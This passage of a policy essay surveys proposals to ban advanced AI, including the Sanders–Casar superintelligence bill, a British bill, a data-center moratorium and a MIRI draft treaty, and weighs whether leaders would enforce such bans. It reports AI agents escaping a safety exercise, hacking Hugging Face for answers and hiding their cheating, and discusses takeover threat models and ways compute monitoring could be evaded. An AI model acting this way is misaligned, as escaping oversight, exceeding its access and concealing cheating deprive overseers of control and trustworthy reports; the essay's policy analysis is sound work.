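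| Tacit skill | Little | Some, but weavers could copy a loom | A great deal | A great deal, which surviving geneticists kept | Little; volunteers rebuilt a program from a book |
| How long it lasted | 142 years | 45 years | Still in force | About 16 years | Relaxed after more than two decades |

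## What lawmakers and campaigners have proposed to forbid in AI

The American ban on private nuclear weapons work has lasted largely because the government can control uranium and plutonium. Most people who want to ban advanced AI hope to control chips in the same way, since the largest training runs need thousands of them. Their proposals range from stopping data center construction to stopping a whole line of research. By early December 2026, none of the national or international proposals had become law, although voters had approved some local limits on data centers.

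In March 2023 more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the companies wouldn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. This limit was vague, because nobody can measure in advance whether an unfinished model will be more powerful than GPT-4. A statement of October 2025, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called instead for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted both texts in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, and six months later he proposed a ban on superintelligence.

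### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The bill's definition had narrowed since they announced it. Their early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release for the finished bill, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", which would exclude a system that only equalled people.

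The second half of the definition covers any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government, whether or not it is generally intelligent. A system that was mediocre at most tasks but could plan a devastating pandemic might therefore count as superintelligence under the bill.

The bill would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute a superintelligent system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. This part of the ban would be permanent. But a developer can test for superintelligence only once a system exists, or nearly exists, so the sponsors added a second rule for "advanced" AI that officials could apply earlier. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House bill generally defines advanced AI as a system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new Department of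 Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year.

A good AI chip in 2025 did roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that speed, a thousand chips would take about 58 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, and a hundred thousand would take about 14 hours. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above this threshold by the middle of 2025, so the rule would cover the leading companies' ordinary products.

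Work on these systems would stop on the day the bill became law. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, and companies couldn't deploy unreleased systems. People could keep using existing chatbots. The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, so a president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving jobs there unfilled. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and approval for each system before deploying it.

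Casar said the bill also targets *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human input, a process that worried I. J. Good in the 1960s. He added that the bill prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The rule on self-improvement may be the hardest to apply, because the sponsors say AI can already automate research into smarter AI. Officials would have to decide how much a human must contribute before a company's research counts as human work.

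Company decision-makers, and people acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other people could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, a sanction the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and forfeit related assets and intellectual property. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

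#### Systems, research and publication

The bill targets AI systems, and none of the prohibitions its sponsors list covers writing a paper about AI, teaching a class or reading a textbook. In the queen's kingdom, the explosive's recipe would stay in the library, but nobody could mix a large batch. Most of the bill therefore forbids using the knowledge, temporarily for advanced systems and permanently for superintelligence. Licensing would later replace the temporary ban. Destroying a finished superintelligence would also destroy records, because its trained weights hold what the developers achieved.

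The line between systems and research is less clear in practice, because AI researchers learn much of what they know by training models and seeing what happens. Meta's Llama 3.1, whose largest version took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, has been free to download since 2024, and university researchers adapt it for their own experiments. If the bill's final wording is as broad as The Standard's description, those researchers would have to stop modifying the model during the pause. The ban on distributing superintelligence would also stop a developer from publishing such a system's weights. The bill would therefore restrict some study and publication, but not theory or smaller experiments.

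The sponsors use the words "no person or entity" for the permanent ban, and their summary includes no exception for the armed forces or intelligence agencies. By the test applied earlier to the queen, this makes their stated fear of harm more believable.

Both bills remain in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) rated them unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. If they do not become law before a new Congress meets in January 2027, they will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, has asked fellow Democrats to make the ban a priority from the new Congress's first day.

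S. 2938, the Senate bill with the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, is a milder proposal, an example of licensing without a ban. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy information about each system, including its training and design, for a federal evaluation programme. According to congress.wiki, anyone who deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill hasn't become law either.

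### The British bill

Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligence, which Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* two weeks before Sanders introduced his bill. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a supporter who told colleagues that a superintelligence built in Britain would be like a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres", under nobody's command, and argued that a country can't be truly sovereign if it allows such a threat to develop on its soil.

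This is fear of harm, but it is close to the fear of losing power, since the speaker worries that the machine itself would take control away from the state. The rulers Acemoglu and Robinson describe worry instead that an invention will help a rival replace them.

ControlAI, a campaign group involved with the British bill, says it is working with lawmakers in other countries on similar bans. The British bill is still a proposal and, like the American one, would forbid building a certain kind of system.

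### Stopping the data centers

Sanders's earlier bill, S. 4214, would forbid anyone to start or continue building or upgrading an AI data center from the day it became law. These centers are sites full of computers used to develop or run AI models on a large scale. Existing centers could keep operating with the equipment they had.

A site would also count as an AI data center, whatever its owner used it for, if its power capacity exceeded 20 megawatts and it was equipped either to supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers or to cool individual components with liquid. An inspector could check these features without knowing what the computers were calculating. But the definition would also cover machines that have little to do with AI. El Capitan, the supercomputer that the Livermore laboratory uses to simulate nuclear weapons, draws about 30 megawatts and has liquid cooling.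 Read literally, the bill would stop the government from upgrading it. Among the American proposals, this one comes closest to restricting computing in general.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. The conditions include government approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses, a way to share the companies' wealth with the public, no increase in consumers' electricity bills, and a right for affected communities to reject a project. A law that required only safety testing wouldn't meet these conditions, though Congress could always repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law.

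The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, which at first would probably mean almost every country. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The bill sets no fine or prison term for building in violation of it.

Two of the four fears appear in the bill's opening findings. Sanders quotes executives who predict that AI will replace at least half of all entry-level office jobs, and Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee in March 2026 and hasn't become law.

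Voters decided roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centers in November 2026 and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to a count Landes cites in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The voters mainly objected to higher utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, not to AI research. Landes rightly warns against treating these votes as support for a ban on superintelligence. A town that rejects a data center is making a planning decision, and the company can build it in another county.

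### The agreement drafted at MIRI

The most far-reaching of these proposals came in November 2025 from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop AI from becoming more capable anywhere in the world, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI.

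The limits on computing would work like this:

1. The United States and China lead a coalition and sit on an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states. A technical body coordinates the restrictions and the inspections.
2. Members ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
3. Intelligence agencies and police find the AI chips that already exist, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.
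4. The coalition gathers these chips in monitored facilities and tracks new ones from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them.
5. Monitors check what the chips are doing, beginning with whether they are running existing models or training new ones.

A thousand of the same chips would reach the treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations in about six days, and eight would reach the lower limit in about a week. Two well-known models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times as many operations as the upper limit would allow.

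Scher and colleagues want the agreement to cover every country. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. States outside the coalition would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, the coalition would act to disrupt the project.

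#### The ban on research

A limit on computation would weaken over time if research continued, because better methods let developers get more skill from the same number of operations. If the computation needed for a given level of skill fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a training run at the treaty's limit would match one that had previously needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research as well.

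Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence, especially better AI algorithms, and research that would make it impossible to check compliance with the treaty. A method for training strong models on ordinary home computers would presumably fall into the second category, since inspectors who monitor specialised chips would not detect the training. So might a cheaper way to make the chips, because the plan depends on only a few factories making them. Improving algorithms is a large part of what AI researchers do, though Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted.

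The proposed checks on research, which include interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers, are much weaker than the checks on chips. Chips leave sales records and use electricity, but a new mathematical idea may leave no trace until someone tests it. Large tests would show up in the monitored facilities, but a researcher can try many ideas on small models, and any run below 10²² operations would need no permission. Inspectors would have to learn about such work from the people doing it or their colleagues.

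The MIRI draft would forbid study, one of the six acts, and of all the proposals it comes closest to suppressing knowledge in the full sense. In one respect it goes further than the born secret doctrine, which forbids Americans to share nuclear weapons data but lets government laboratories go on producing it. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments would have to stop the forbidden research too. Most of the governments in the historical cases kept for themselves the knowledge they denied to others. Scher and colleagues cannot make that exception, because neither superpower would accept the ban unless it could check that the other was obeying.

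No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist. They include a staged version that builds up to the full agreement.

### Classifying the mathematics

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, has said that American officials considered something similar. In December 2024, on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast, he described meetings that he and his partner Ben Horowitz had with Biden administration officials that spring. By his account, the officials expected a few large companies to run AI under close government control and discouraged him from funding start-ups. When he objected that universities everywhere teach the mathematics behind AI, he said, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to this mathematics.

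Andreessen didn't name the officials, and none has publicly confirmed the remark. He also had an interest in the story, since he had endorsed Donald Trump that summer and gave the meetings as one of his reasons. His account could still be true, but the administration's published policy was at odds with it. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting models whose weights anyone can download, and recommended monitoring for evidence of danger instead. In January 2025 the department issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most powerful models, but it exempted weights that developers had already published. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025.

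Officials would also have needed a new law. The born secret doctrine covers only nuclear information. Under the ordinary rules, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so it can't classify a professor's privately funded theorem. It could put a secrecy order on a patent application, but most of the mathematics in question is linear algebra and calculus that university students learn in their first years. An official may have made the comparison as a warning or as speculation, but there is no sign that anyone drafted a plan to act on it.

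### Cutting research ties with China

In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with many Chinese institutions, to invest in Chinese AI, and to import AI technology from China or export it there. Critics pointed out that downloading a Chinese model might count as importing it, which could carry up to 20 years in prison under existing export law. The bill hasn't passed.

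That September the House of Representatives approved a measure in the annual defence bill to deny federal research money to scientists who had recently collaborated with certain institutions linked to China and other rival states. It would not have forbidden the scientists' work. Universities opposed the measure, and Congress left it out of the final law.

The executive branch has already narrowed official cooperation with China. When the two countries renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded sensitive new technologies such as AI. American scientists may still write papers with Chinese colleagues, subject to export rules that generally exempt published research. These measures respond to what Bostrom called an enemy hazard and are meant to slow China's AI while America's continues.

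### What is already law

The main American restriction in force limits exports of advanced AI chips to China. It began in October 2022, and the government has since loosened some of the rules. Within the country, Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models, according to The Standard.

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified harm, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The act also uses the figure of 10²⁵ operations, but only to decide which models need extra safety checks. A company whose model exceeds that threshold has to notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, whereas Sanders and Casar's bill would require it to stop work.

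| Measure | What it forbids | Where the line falls | Nearest of the six acts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, US | Building or distributing superintelligence; work on advanced AI during a pause | Capability for the ban; 10²⁵ operations for the pause | Forbidding use, then licensing | In committee |
| British superintelligence bill | Building superintelligence in Britain | Capability | Forbidding use | Proposed |
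| S. 2938, US | Deploying advanced AI without federal evaluation | 10²⁶ operations | Licensing | Proposed |
| Data center moratorium, US | Building or upgrading AI data centers | AI work at scale, or 20 megawatts with dense or liquid-cooled equipment | Forbidding use | In committee |
| Local ballot measures, US | Some new data centers | Varies by place | None; local planning | About 33 passed |
| MIRI draft agreement | Large training runs; research towards superintelligence or against verification | 10²⁴ operations; 10²² for monitoring | Forbidding study and use | A researchers' draft |
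| Hawley's China bill, US | AI research with many Chinese institutions; trade in AI technology | Nationality | Forbidding study in part | Not passed |
| EU AI Act | Certain uses of AI | Type of use | Forbidding use | In force |

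## Would leaders suppress advanced AI? The argument premise by premise

Individual lawmakers and researchers wrote the proposals to ban advanced AI, but the governments of the United States and China would have to carry them out, since the leading AI companies are in those two countries. The argument that their leaders would suppress advanced AI out of fear has five premises:

1. Leaders come to fear advanced AI.
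2. Their fear outweighs what they expect to gain from it.
3. They can enforce a ban.
4. Rival states do not defeat the ban.
5. The limit on AI grows into a limit on knowledge or computing in general.

If premises 1 to 4 hold, leaders would ban advanced AI, and if premise 5 also holds, they would extend the ban to computing. If each premise has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance of a ban by this route is about 24 per cent and the chance of the extension is about 17 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is only an illustration. A government could also restrict AI for reasons other than fear of it, such as voters' electricity bills.

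### How frightened leaders are

Much of the current alarm dates from July 2026, when more than a thousand of OpenAI's *agents*, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment, and according to Axios they tried to hide their cheating. In September, Dario Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

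President Trump first denied the danger. On 14 September he wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and called AI and data centers "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" (The New Republic, *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*). Ten days later, before a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence", his name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

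His tone changed after the Democrats won the midterm elections in November. He told CBS News that the risks were manageable, that he didn't "mind guardrails" and that he would work with Democrats on them. But he opposed any rules that would put America in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Financial Express's *'China has no guardrails'*.

Reports differ on what he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He called AI "almost completely good" apart from "some bad elements". Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", but Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" in place of "robust". Opposing "robust" regulation would mean rejecting strong American rules, while opposing "globalist" regulation would mean rejecting only international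 control. The next day he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

Trump now admits a danger that he denied in September. But the change came days after an election defeat, so a desire for votes may explain it just as well as fear. The danger he mentions most often is that China will get ahead, and a leader with that fear will want more AI.

Chinese officials had taken the risk more seriously for longer. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers American researchers were warning about. Thorbecke's newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that a government safety framework mentions that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump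 rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

That same week, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the strongest warning, an essay on an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view, as the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*. He also notes that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to what the essay warns about.

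American voters seem more worried than their president. A POLITICO poll in September found that more voters favoured pausing development of more advanced AI than opposed it, and that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026) reports these figures even though its writer sides with Trump. In an August survey by the news site Heatmap, 75 per cent opposed data centers in their own communities. Neither poll measures how many people would vote on the issue, but Trump's offer to work with Democrats suggests he noticed the public mood.

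Some writers think leaders have no good reason to be afraid. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two longtime critics of predictions of environmental catastrophe, argues that the Hugging Face agents were using tactics they had learned and had no will of their own. The writers expect new risks to look much like old ones and to need less sweeping remedies. If leaders agree, they will treat AI roughly as they treat hacking, by passing security rules.

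A leader can fear a swarm of AI agents without believing that it has a will. Paul Christiano, who used to run safety work at the US government's main AI agency, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He thinks an out-of-control swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and might succeed. This warning seems especially likely to frighten a ruler, because the ruler would be the target. Still, no leader of a major AI power has publicly said that AI is too dangerous to build.

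### Fear against gain

Acemoglu and Robinson built their model of the political replacement effect for factories and railways, so applying it to AI is an inference. In the model, rulers are less likely to block a technology when the gain from it is larger or when they face a foreign rival, and more likely to block it when upheaval makes them easier to remove.

Leaders expect the gain to be enormous. Days into his second term, Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private venture to build AI infrastructure. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty he was drafting with colleagues at MIRI, Scher (2025) compares AI with chlorofluorocarbons, which governments agreed to phase out in 1987. He puts the chlorofluorocarbon market at about $10 billion at that time and the chip designer Nvidia at $4 trillion. This exaggerates the difference, because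 it seems to compare a year's sales with a whole company's value. Nvidia's sales in its 2025 financial year were about $130 billion, or thirteen times the chlorofluorocarbon figure. AI is still a much bigger business to give up, and many more people would lobby to keep it.

The United States also has a foreign rival in AI. Trump told CBS, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," which is nearly the reasoning of the queen who allows the explosive because a neighbour might invade.

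Upheaval is harder to judge. AI could put many voters out of work, and it could make a few companies rich enough to challenge a government. In the model, both give a ruler reason to block it. But Trump has to leave office in January 2029, so upheaval after that would do him little personal harm. The Chinese Communist Party expects to rule for decades and has more to lose from slow change. It is also very secure by most measures, and AI helps its police watch the population. If AI makes a ruler safer, the replacement effect disappears.

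With superintelligence, the invention itself is dangerous, which the model leaves out. Suppose the queen's explosive would raise output by a tenth but has a one in ten chance of destroying the whole kingdom, including her castle. Her expected income would fall to 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of what it was, so she would forbid the explosive even if no rebel could reach her.

If a neighbouring king is also making enough of the explosive to destroy both kingdoms, her chance of survival falls to 0.9 before she decides anything. If the two stockpiles could explode independently, her own still adds danger, and she gets 0.89 by allowing the explosive and 0.90 by forbidding it. But if both would explode for the same reason, for instance because nobody knows how to store the explosive safely, her own stockpile adds no danger, and she gets 0.99 by allowing it and 0.90 by forbidding it. A leader who thinks that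 a rival will build superintelligence anyway, and that it will turn out either safe or fatal for everyone, has little reason to stop alone.

The one-in-ten risk is close to some experts' estimates. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Scher puts the median view of the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts at "something like" a 10 per cent chance that the technology kills everyone. In the group's 2023 survey, the median was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. With a 10 per cent risk, any gain above about 11 per cent would pass the queen's test. But she counts the end of the kingdom only as lost income, and anyone who values the lives of its people would demand a far larger gain, or refuse.

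The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, said in response to the Sanders and Casar bill that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs because of predictions that may be wrong. Supporters of a ban can reply that the bill would let people keep the AI they already have, so they would lose only the added benefits of more capable systems. Nobody knows how large those benefits would be. Leaders who believe their own optimistic speeches about AI will think a ban gives up a great deal, and in his speeches so far Trump has shown far more enthusiasm than worry.

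### Enforcing a ban on AI

Governments are better equipped to stop large AI projects than they were to suppress most of the knowledge in the historical cases. Chhabra (2025), who handles national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that advanced AI chips and the tools for making them were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap with the United States. Scher thinks about three factories worldwide make the crucial part of these chips, so inspectors could count what leaves each one.

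Large data centers are hard to hide. One H100, a common AI chip from Nvidia, uses about as much power as an average home, so 50,000 of them draw as much as a town. Companies also announce their big sites to advertise the jobs. Scher is much less sure about detecting small ones. His treaty would make owners report any group of chips equivalent to eight H100s, which cost $200,000 to $300,000, and he hopes most owners are companies that obey the law. But the United States would have to know whether China was making its own citizens report their chips, and he admits this would be hard to check.

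Inspectors who had found the chips would still need to know what the chips were doing. Scher describes three methods, all at an early stage:

- The chips themselves could record and report their work. This would give the most detail, but the chips may belong to a hostile government with every means to tamper with them.
- Inspectors could divide the chips into small groups and slow the connections between them. In training a large model, groups must constantly exchange their updates to the weights. Groups that only run a finished model hardly need to communicate, so this work could continue. Better ways of training over slow connections would weaken the method.
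- The owner could disclose what the chips had computed, and inspectors could repeat a small sample elsewhere to see whether the results matched.

American export controls show how companies can get around a restriction on chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* describes an Anthropic paper citing an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chip company, would provide only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese models were still close to the best American ones. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, rented time in foreign data centers, and distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and wants tighter controls, so it may underrate Chinese engineers' skill.

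A worldwide ban would close some of these leaks. Chinese developers can rent American chips abroad because using them there is legal, and they can distil the best American models because American companies keep making better ones. If nobody trained new frontier models, there would be nothing stronger to copy. Chip smuggling would still be a problem, but a smuggler would have to hide a great many chips in one place.

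Downloadable models are a bigger difficulty. Chinese developers promote them partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence. Copies are already on computers all over the world, and no government can recall them. A ban could therefore stop people from building stronger systems, but not from using the ones that anyone can download today.

A ban would also weaken over time as training takes less computation. At the chip speed used earlier, eight good AI chips would need about 20 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of skill had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, after four years the same eight chips could train a model as skilled as today's 10²⁵-operation model in about four months. An inspector could no longer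 find the project by looking for a building that uses as much power as a town.

The pace might slow under a ban, because researchers learn which methods work by testing them on large numbers of chips. Cooperating governments could therefore probably stop the biggest training runs for several years, and perhaps longer if they restricted research too. That is longer than the few months a single company's pause can provide, but much shorter than the Catholic Church's 142 years.

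### What rivals would do

Most of the governments in the historical cases could enforce a ban only at home, and many dropped theirs when their neighbours did well without one. Amodei (2026) thinks AI is such a case. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

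He does want to slow down. In his September essay, he argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can cheat and deceive, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The November essay proposes laws requiring companies to assess risks, submit to independent tests and admit outside evaluators. It also proposes a waiting period, possibly 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, and safety conditions companies would have to meet before going further. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei hopes to keep China behind meanwhile with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment,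 a ban on remote use of American data centers, and better protection of company secrets, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly obedient system could escape human control if it went too far beyond human understanding. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they also wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence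 than give up human control of the future, and that it had paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost".

OpenAI would measure capability mainly by *perplexity*, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, notes two gaps in the plan. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from letting a model reason in steps. OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

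Supporters of a ban think all this is too weak. Sanders told Amodei that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the gas. Common Dreams (2026) collects other replies. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that nothing in the essay would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably tell whether a model will become dangerous, so companies could carry on with "a stamp of approval". Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agreed with much of the essay but criticized Anthropic's record, saying that the only federal bill it had lobbied for would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

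These critics mostly address what American companies should do, but Amodei's main objection is about China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, addresses the disagreement more directly. Mowshowitz thinks that Amodei has in mind a pause by the United States alone, and that America's lead makes even a unilateral pause less risky than Amodei suggests. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei would, his objection is about enforcement, and inspections might answer it; if not, it rests on his belief that companies can build AI safely, which Mowshowitz says he asserts without explaining.

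Scher offers a reason to think rivals might join. A country with more nuclear weapons than its enemy has an advantage, but a country that builds a superintelligence it can't control is destroyed along with everyone else. Suppose the queen and the neighbouring king both believe that the stronger explosive will let its owner rule both kingdoms. Each will go on making it whatever the other does, and a promise to stop is worth very little without inspectors. If they instead believe that a large enough charge will destroy both kingdoms, neither has a reason to make one, even in secret, once the other has stopped, though both would still need proof.

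Trump's September slogan, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", fits the view that AI is a contest whose winner would dominate the other side. The *Qiushi* essay is closer to the view that everyone could lose. A leader who isn't sure which view is right will probably keep building AI while talking about safety, as both governments are doing now.

The two governments do cooperate a little. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. jacquesthibs cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's brief account of the talks adds little. Neither leader has proposed limiting what AI can do.

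Amodei's plan also has conflicting aims, since he wants to cooperate with China on safety while cutting off its chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's September essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers". Chinese leaders who see pacing as a way to keep them permanently behind have no reason to accept it. Chip controls make it safer for America to slow down alone, but they probably make a joint ban harder to agree on.

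Sanders said his bill would direct the US government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide. The current president has rejected international control, though a later one might carry out the directive. For now, rivalry is the weakest point in the argument for a ban on advanced AI.

### From AI to all computing

Even if the United States and China agreed to stop developing advanced AI, they would have little reason to give up ordinary computers. Scher's limits leave out gaming hardware, and the treaty he describes would let people keep running finished models. A limit on AI would become a limit on computing only if something lowered its threshold enough to cover ordinary computers.

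Better training methods could do that. Suppose governments banned training AI to a level of skill that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today, and the number of operations needed fell by two-thirds every year. After ten years, reaching that level would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a good gaming computer could perform in about two days. Governments would then have to license gaming computers, restrict research into more efficient training, or let the ban lapse.

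The fall probably can't go on at that rate for a decade, especially if nobody may run large experiments. But the calculation explains why some supporters of a ban also want to stop research. Scher calls a ban on AI research "only a little crazy", since governments already forbid some kinds of research. A successful ban would limit one branch of knowledge and protect ordinary computing from tighter rules, but if it failed, officials would have to decide what to do about gaming computers.

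American officials relaxed export rules on encryption once any ordinary computer could run a strong cipher, instead of extending the rules to computers or to the mathematics taught in universities. This suggests that leaders would also relax controls on advanced AI if ordinary computers could run it. A much more frightened government might behave differently, but it would have to believe that any gaming computer could produce a catastrophe, and persuade voters, companies and its own ministries to accept inspections of millions of machines.

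Leaders could also control knowledge by controlling AI, without taking away anyone's computer. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks centralised control of AI is a much greater danger than a machine takeover, because AI "will mediate all of our information diet". If people get most of their answers from a few approved systems, whoever approves those systems can decide what they leave out. People could still look for the missing information in a library, but fewer would do so.

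China already does something like this. Since 2023 it has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to keep their output in line with "core socialist values". This is a more realistic way for leaders to suppress knowledge than a ban on computing, because the state gives up little and keeps the benefits of AI. A warning like LeCun's is therefore also relevant to safety rules, since licensing only a few companies to build strong models leaves a censor fewer companies to control.

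### Three possible outcomes

The same fear could lead to a ban on the most capable systems, a state monopoly, or the general suppression of computing, but each outcome depends on different premises.

| Outcome | What has to be true | What already points that way | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the most capable systems | Leaders fear AI more than they value the gain, can enforce a ban, and trust rivals to stop | Bills in the US and Britain; talk of "joint guardrails"; short pauses by two companies | No inspections that the United States and China would both accept |
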